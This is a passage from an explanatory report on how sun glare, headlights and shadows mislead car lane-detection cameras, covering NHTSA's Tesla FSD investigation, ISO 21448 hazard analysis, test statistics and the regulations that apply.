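Aher suggests matching the response to the camera's health. If the camera is degraded, the car increases its following distance, gives the automation less authority or checks the camera against another sensor. If the camera's condition is critical, the car issues an alert, requests a takeover or performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe state. The response should also depend on the cause. When traffic hides the lane lines, a longer following distance uncovers them. In glare, the car can slow down and hold the path it had before the light hit the lens. *SoilingNet* (2019) proposes locating the dirty area of a lens so that software can lower its confidence there and keep using the rest of the image, an approach that would also suit glare.

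In driver assistance, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and may have to correct the steering at once. One issue in the US investigation into Tesla crashes is whether systems warn drivers in time when visibility worsens. With higher automation, the driver may be looking elsewhere. A draft standard for automated lane keeping from the Indian testing body ARAI lists a missing lane marking among the events that require the car to ask the driver to take over. United Nations rules require the car to switch off films and other activities on its own displays when it makes such a request.

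Drivers in simulator experiments typically take control within about three seconds of an alert, but some need much longer. A hand on the wheel doesn't mean the driver has understood the traffic. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to give an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

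At 25 metres per second, the car travels 250 metres in those 10 seconds. The Mobileye camera in the Minnesota test tracked lines to between 83 and 99 metres, so even with a clear view it sees only the road the car will cover in the first three to four seconds. If glare then hides the lines and the car holds its heading on a straight road with an error of 0.2 degrees, it drifts 87 centimetres over the 250 metres, slightly more than the 85 centimetres it has to spare. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as the warning appears, it travels only 150 metres in the 10 seconds and drifts 52 centimetres.

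## How can a manufacturer show that the vehicle is safe in these conditions?

A manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe in each condition separately. It identifies the conditions that can mislead the cameras, tests each one often enough to set an upper bound on the failure rate, limits where the system may run, and monitors the cars after they are sold. The crashes that regulators are now examining show why this evidence matters, although they provide little information about lane-line detection.

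### Crashes in sun glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after the car entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. An engineering analysis can provide the basis for a recall, according to the trade paper TTNews.

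On 28 November 2023, a Model Y running FSD struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Tesla settled with her family in June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入*, 2026).

The alleged defect is in the FSD software that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

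None of this shows that lane segmentation caused the crashes. They involve sun glare, fog and dust, not railing shadows or oncoming headlights, and the driving system's perception, planning and warnings all contribute. In further crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is a failure of obstacle detection rather than lane segmentation.

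A crash rate also can't be calculated from nine crashes alone, because it requires the distance driven in each condition. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is analysing six more recent incidents.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered demands in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public and could support more than one reading, though its title is suggestive. Another demand concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

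The letter also asks about "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, Tesla said in April 2025 that this technique eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If the technique means feeding the network raw sensor values, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore detail in saturated pixels.

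Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The agency doesn't appear to have closed the case or sought a recall since.

### Headlights that are too bright

Some glare comes from faulty headlights on other cars. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 20,349 Model 3 and Model Y cars in the US because their dipped beams were too strong. Tesla was still developing a remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V507* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalling 20,000 US Vehicles Over Excessively Bright Low-Beam Headlights* (2026) describes the safety risk as reduced visibility for oncoming drivers.

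This is weaker evidence about lane cameras than it first seems, because the excess light hardly ever shines straight into an approaching lens. The US limit is 125 candela for light that leaves the lamp at 10 degrees or more above the horizontal, and the lamps reached up to 230.1. With the headlight 0.65 metres above the road and an oncoming camera at 1.4 metres, as assumed earlier, the camera enters that zone only within about 4 metres of the lamp.

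However, rain, snow and fog can scatter the light back, which is why NHTSA (2026) refused Tesla's request to treat the fault as harmless. Tesla had tested two cars on a proving ground in a single scenario, with oncoming traffic, a clear sky and a dry road. The agency found that this was no evidence about bad weather and that the test method was not meant to measure this kind of glare. A manufacturer defending a lane detector with clear-weather results would face the same objection.

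### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. A car can still steer along a shadow when its camera works to specification and its network runs as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then reduce the risk in all the known ones until what remains is acceptable. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that starts the hazardous behaviour through an insufficiency. The insufficiency may be in a component's performance, such as a network's reliance on local contrast, or in the specification, such as a rule that does not cover the scene.

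For example, suppose a guardrail 0.7 metres high stands 1.5 metres to the left of the car's left lane line, and the sun shines from the left at right angles to the road. The shadow of the rail's top edge lands inside the lane when the sun is less than about 25 degrees above the horizon. If the network mistakes that edge for the left line, the error depends on whether it can also use the right line.

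| Height of the sun | Shadow edge inside the lane | Car's sideways error, both lines in use | Car's sideways error, only the false line in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 18° | 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 16° | 0.9 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 14° | 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |

When the software uses both lines, the car stays in its lane in every row, because it has 0.85 metres to spare. A lane-width check with a tolerance of 40 centimetres would also reject all these false lines. Neither protection works when the right line has worn away or a lorry hides it. Software that then relies on one line and the usual lane width steers the car out of its lane when the sun is less than about 16.6 degrees above the horizon.

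The analysis shows that the hazard is a rail shadow combined with a missing lane line, and that part of the insufficiency lies in a fallback rule meant to make the car safer. A team that tested rail shadows only on freshly painted roads would not find this hazard.

### What zero failures prove

Tests have to vary the height of the sun, the rail, the paint, the traffic and the car's speed. Simulation can cover many combinations, and tests on a track with a real rail can check whether simulated shadows cause the same errors as real ones. In late March at the latitude of Frankfurt, the shadow edge takes about half an hour to move between 0.85 metres inside the lane and the lane's centre as the sun rises or sinks, so one pass every three minutes gives about ten trials.

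Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a vehicle passes ten trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit falls to about 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure, and to about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If the vehicle fails any trials, the manufacturer needs more of them to show the same limit.

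| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,510 |

The trials must also be independent, and 300 passes along one rail are not, for the same reason that neighbouring video frames are not. If the network fails only on rails of a different shape, all 300 passes will miss the failure. The team also must not keep testing until it gets a clean run and then report only that run.

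The same reasoning applies to the recalled headlights. Tesla's supplier measured 25 right-hand lamps, the brightest at 230.1 candela. A member of the public objected that the maximum from so small a sample is not the maximum of all lamps, and NHTSA agreed with this analysis. Even if the 25 were a random sample, up to 11 per cent of all such lamps, or those on about 2,300 of the recalled cars, could be brighter than the brightest one measured.

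Counting miles driven is an impractical way to show safety for rare outcomes such as deaths. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a system is no worse takes about 250 million miles without a death. A major software update could make part of that record irrelevant, because an earlier version of the system drove those miles. These problems are the main argument for splitting a hazard into steps that engineers can test separately.

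### Reducing the risk and stating what is left

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer can improve the system, restrict its use, have it hand control to the driver in time, or make foreseeable misuse harder. For the rail shadow, the manufacturer could add such scenes to the training data and prevent the software from steering by a single line when that line is new. The car could also calculate the sun's position from the clock and GPS, take the position of rails from a map, and treat any line that appears where the shadow should fall as unreliable.

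Each fix can make the system worse in other conditions. For example, a car that ignores lines where it expects a shadow will sometimes ignore a real lane line that it needs. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the ordinary tests as well as the shadow tests.

The residual risk is an estimate built from the steps of the hazard. All the inputs here are assumed for illustration.

| Step | Assumed value |
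|---|---|
| Rail shadow in the dangerous part of the lane | once per 500 hours |
| Right line missing at the same place | 1 in 20 |
| Network follows the shadow | at most 1 in 100 (300 clean trials) |
| Departure from the lane is fatal | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the four figures gives at most one death per 100 million hours for a car that nobody supervises. A driver who corrects nine out of ten departures lowers this to one per billion hours. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours, so without supervision this shadow alone could account for a tenth of the limit. A hundred triggering conditions with the same risk would add up to ten times the limit.

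The values can be multiplied only if each one is measured under the conditions set by the earlier steps. Old roads, for example, tend to have both old rails and worn paint. If the right line is missing at one rail shadow in five instead of one in twenty, the risk is four times as high. A manufacturer that uses the share of worn lines on all roads would therefore underestimate the risk.

### Limits on where the system may run

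The easiest remedy is often to restrict the system's operational design domain, which is the set of road, light, weather and traffic conditions it is designed to work in. A system that runs only on motorways with a barrier between the carriageways meets far less headlight glare than one that runs on country roads, and the car can check the road type on a map before making the system available.

"No glare" is a much weaker limit. If two cars, each travelling at 25 metres per second, come into view of each other around a bend 100 metres apart, they pass two seconds later. UN rules allow an unresponsive driver ten seconds to take over, so the system has to drive through the glare even if the manual excludes it.

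Frequent handovers to the driver would themselves be dangerous. Dazzle frames make up 1.4 per cent of CULane's test set. If glare took up the same share of driving time and each burst lasted five seconds, a car that handed over control at every burst would do so about every six minutes. Sun glare is more manageable, since the car can predict it and warn the driver a minute in advance. For glare from oncoming headlights, the car can predict only which kinds of road are likely to have it.

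A limit is easier to enforce if it is a quantity the car can measure. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 25 metres per second needs about 90 metres to stop. If glare reduces the distance at which it detects a stationary vehicle to 50 metres, it has to slow to about 17 metres per second (62 kilometres per hour). The manufacturer therefore needs to know the detection distance in every condition. NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility and then to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

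The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car's own equipment cannot correct. Headlights may deal with ordinary darkness, wipers with general rain, and exposure control with a light shining into the lens. By that definition, night alone is not a reason for a system to stop operating, but glare that exposure control fails to correct is.

A company's statements to customers can undermine careful limits on when its system should be used. When a post said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed him would have little reason to take over when the sun came into view. NHTSA quotes the reply among 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do.

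Outsiders can rarely check whether a crash happened inside the declared limits. Two drivers died in October 2025 when their Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes after dark and other vehicles ran into them. Tesla confirmed in its filings that driver assistance was engaged, but blacked out the narratives and the field for the operating area, Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. The crashes show that stopping in a lane is not a safe way to leave the design domain, but they are not evidence about glare or shadow, because it is unknown why the cars stopped.

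More data may become public. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and software versions could stay confidential, but did not find that NHTSA had shown that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

### What the rules require

The main rules say a good deal about process and very little about shadows.

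| Rule | Applies to | Light and visibility | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, where the driver may look away | The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or refusing to start | The car must not cross a lane line |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance under constant supervision | The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the system has to react when it detects them | The system helps to keep the car in its lane, and the driver stays responsible |
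| UL 4600 | Vehicles without a human supervisor (voluntary) | The manufacturer argues that it has covered the hazards of its design domain | No set test |
| US federal standards | New vehicles | Limits on headlamp output, none on what a lane camera must detect | No requirement |
| EU vehicle safety rules | New cars, with separate rules for fully automated vehicles | General duties for automated vehicles, no minimum score for shadow or glare | New cars must have emergency lane keeping |
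| Chinese standards | Driver assistance and automated driving | A recommended national version of ISO 21448 | Recommended lane-keeping tests, and a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance from September 2025 |

A manufacturer following UL 4600 must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. This approach suits hazards like the rail shadow because the manufacturer must also justify its list of hazards. But the standard sets no pass mark, so the value of the safety case depends on how rigorously an independent assessor examines the argument.

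Tests with a fixed procedure usually avoid difficult light, because testers want repeatable results. Under UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking, testers should not drive towards or away from a low sun. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has called for lane support tests without strong shadows across the track. A good result from such a test is therefore not evidence that the vehicle is safe in cast shadows or sun glare.

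US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable federal standards, and the government checks afterwards. Tesla certified its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service in Austin with a few of them on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the supporting data the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Passing the audit would not show that the cars can detect lanes in glare, because no federal standard covers this.

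In Europe, an authority must approve a system before it can be sold. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, but sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request, Popa reports. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Approval for the whole EU depends on a committee of member states. The European Commission moved the committee's meeting to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and the committee may vote then, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The Commission has confirmed that the system needs safety-related changes before approval, Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

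Advance approval lets a regulator ask for separate results for each condition before anyone drives the car. But if the review stays confidential, researchers and buyers cannot know whether the regulator asked for them.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a manufacturer completes 10,000 independent test drives without a failure, and 140 of them involve glare. It can be 95 per cent confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. For glare drives alone, the same calculation gives a limit of 3/140, or 2.1 per cent, about 70 times as high. A system that failed in 1 per cent of glare drives would still have a one-in-four chance of completing all 140 without a failure.

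The average failure rate in a test reflects a fleet's total harm only if the fleet meets the same mix of conditions as the test, so a condition that is rare in the test may still deserve more weight. A commuter who drives east every morning, for example, may face low sun for a tenth of the journey. If the failure rate is 1 per cent in glare and zero elsewhere, the fleet averages one failure in about 7,100 drives. If each condition counts by its share of driving, this commuter's rate is one in 1,000.

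Weather and season change the mix of driving conditions for all drivers at once. An average from a summer test programme includes few wet nights, which are common in November.

Setting a separate failure limit for each condition requires more testing. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in one condition takes 3,000 trials without a failure, so the 24 combinations of light, road surface and traffic in the collection plan described earlier would take 72,000. The manufacturer can reduce this number by setting stricter targets only where a failure would be more severe or more common, and looser ones elsewhere, as long as it states them before the tests begin.

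### Lists that are never complete

No list of test conditions can be complete, as critics of testing by condition point out. New kinds of railing will cast shadows that aren't on the list, and a manufacturer may leave out conditions its system handles badly. ISO 21448 allows for this by treating unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate category. An average over road tests has the same limitation, because it includes only the conditions the cars happened to meet.

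A manufacturer can at least estimate how incomplete its list of triggering conditions is, using a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If cars driving n hours on a random sample of roads meet N₁ kinds of condition exactly once each, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is about N₁/n. With 12 such kinds in 10,000 hours, a new one should turn up about every 830 hours. If the team keeps driving and 15 kinds have been seen exactly once after 100,000 hours, the interval grows to about 6,700 hours.

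The estimate measures how often surprises occur, not how dangerous they are, so a new kind of road marking counts the same as a new kind of shadow that causes a fatal crash. It also fails if the cars stay on a few familiar routes or engineers file every odd event under "other".

The manufacturer has to keep counting rare triggering conditions after the vehicle is sold. The Tesla case shows how this can fail, because a company that cannot search its records uniformly for crashes with the system engaged cannot count these conditions either. False lane lines are even harder to count, because they produce no crash report when the driver corrects the steering and no record at all when the driver doesn't notice them.
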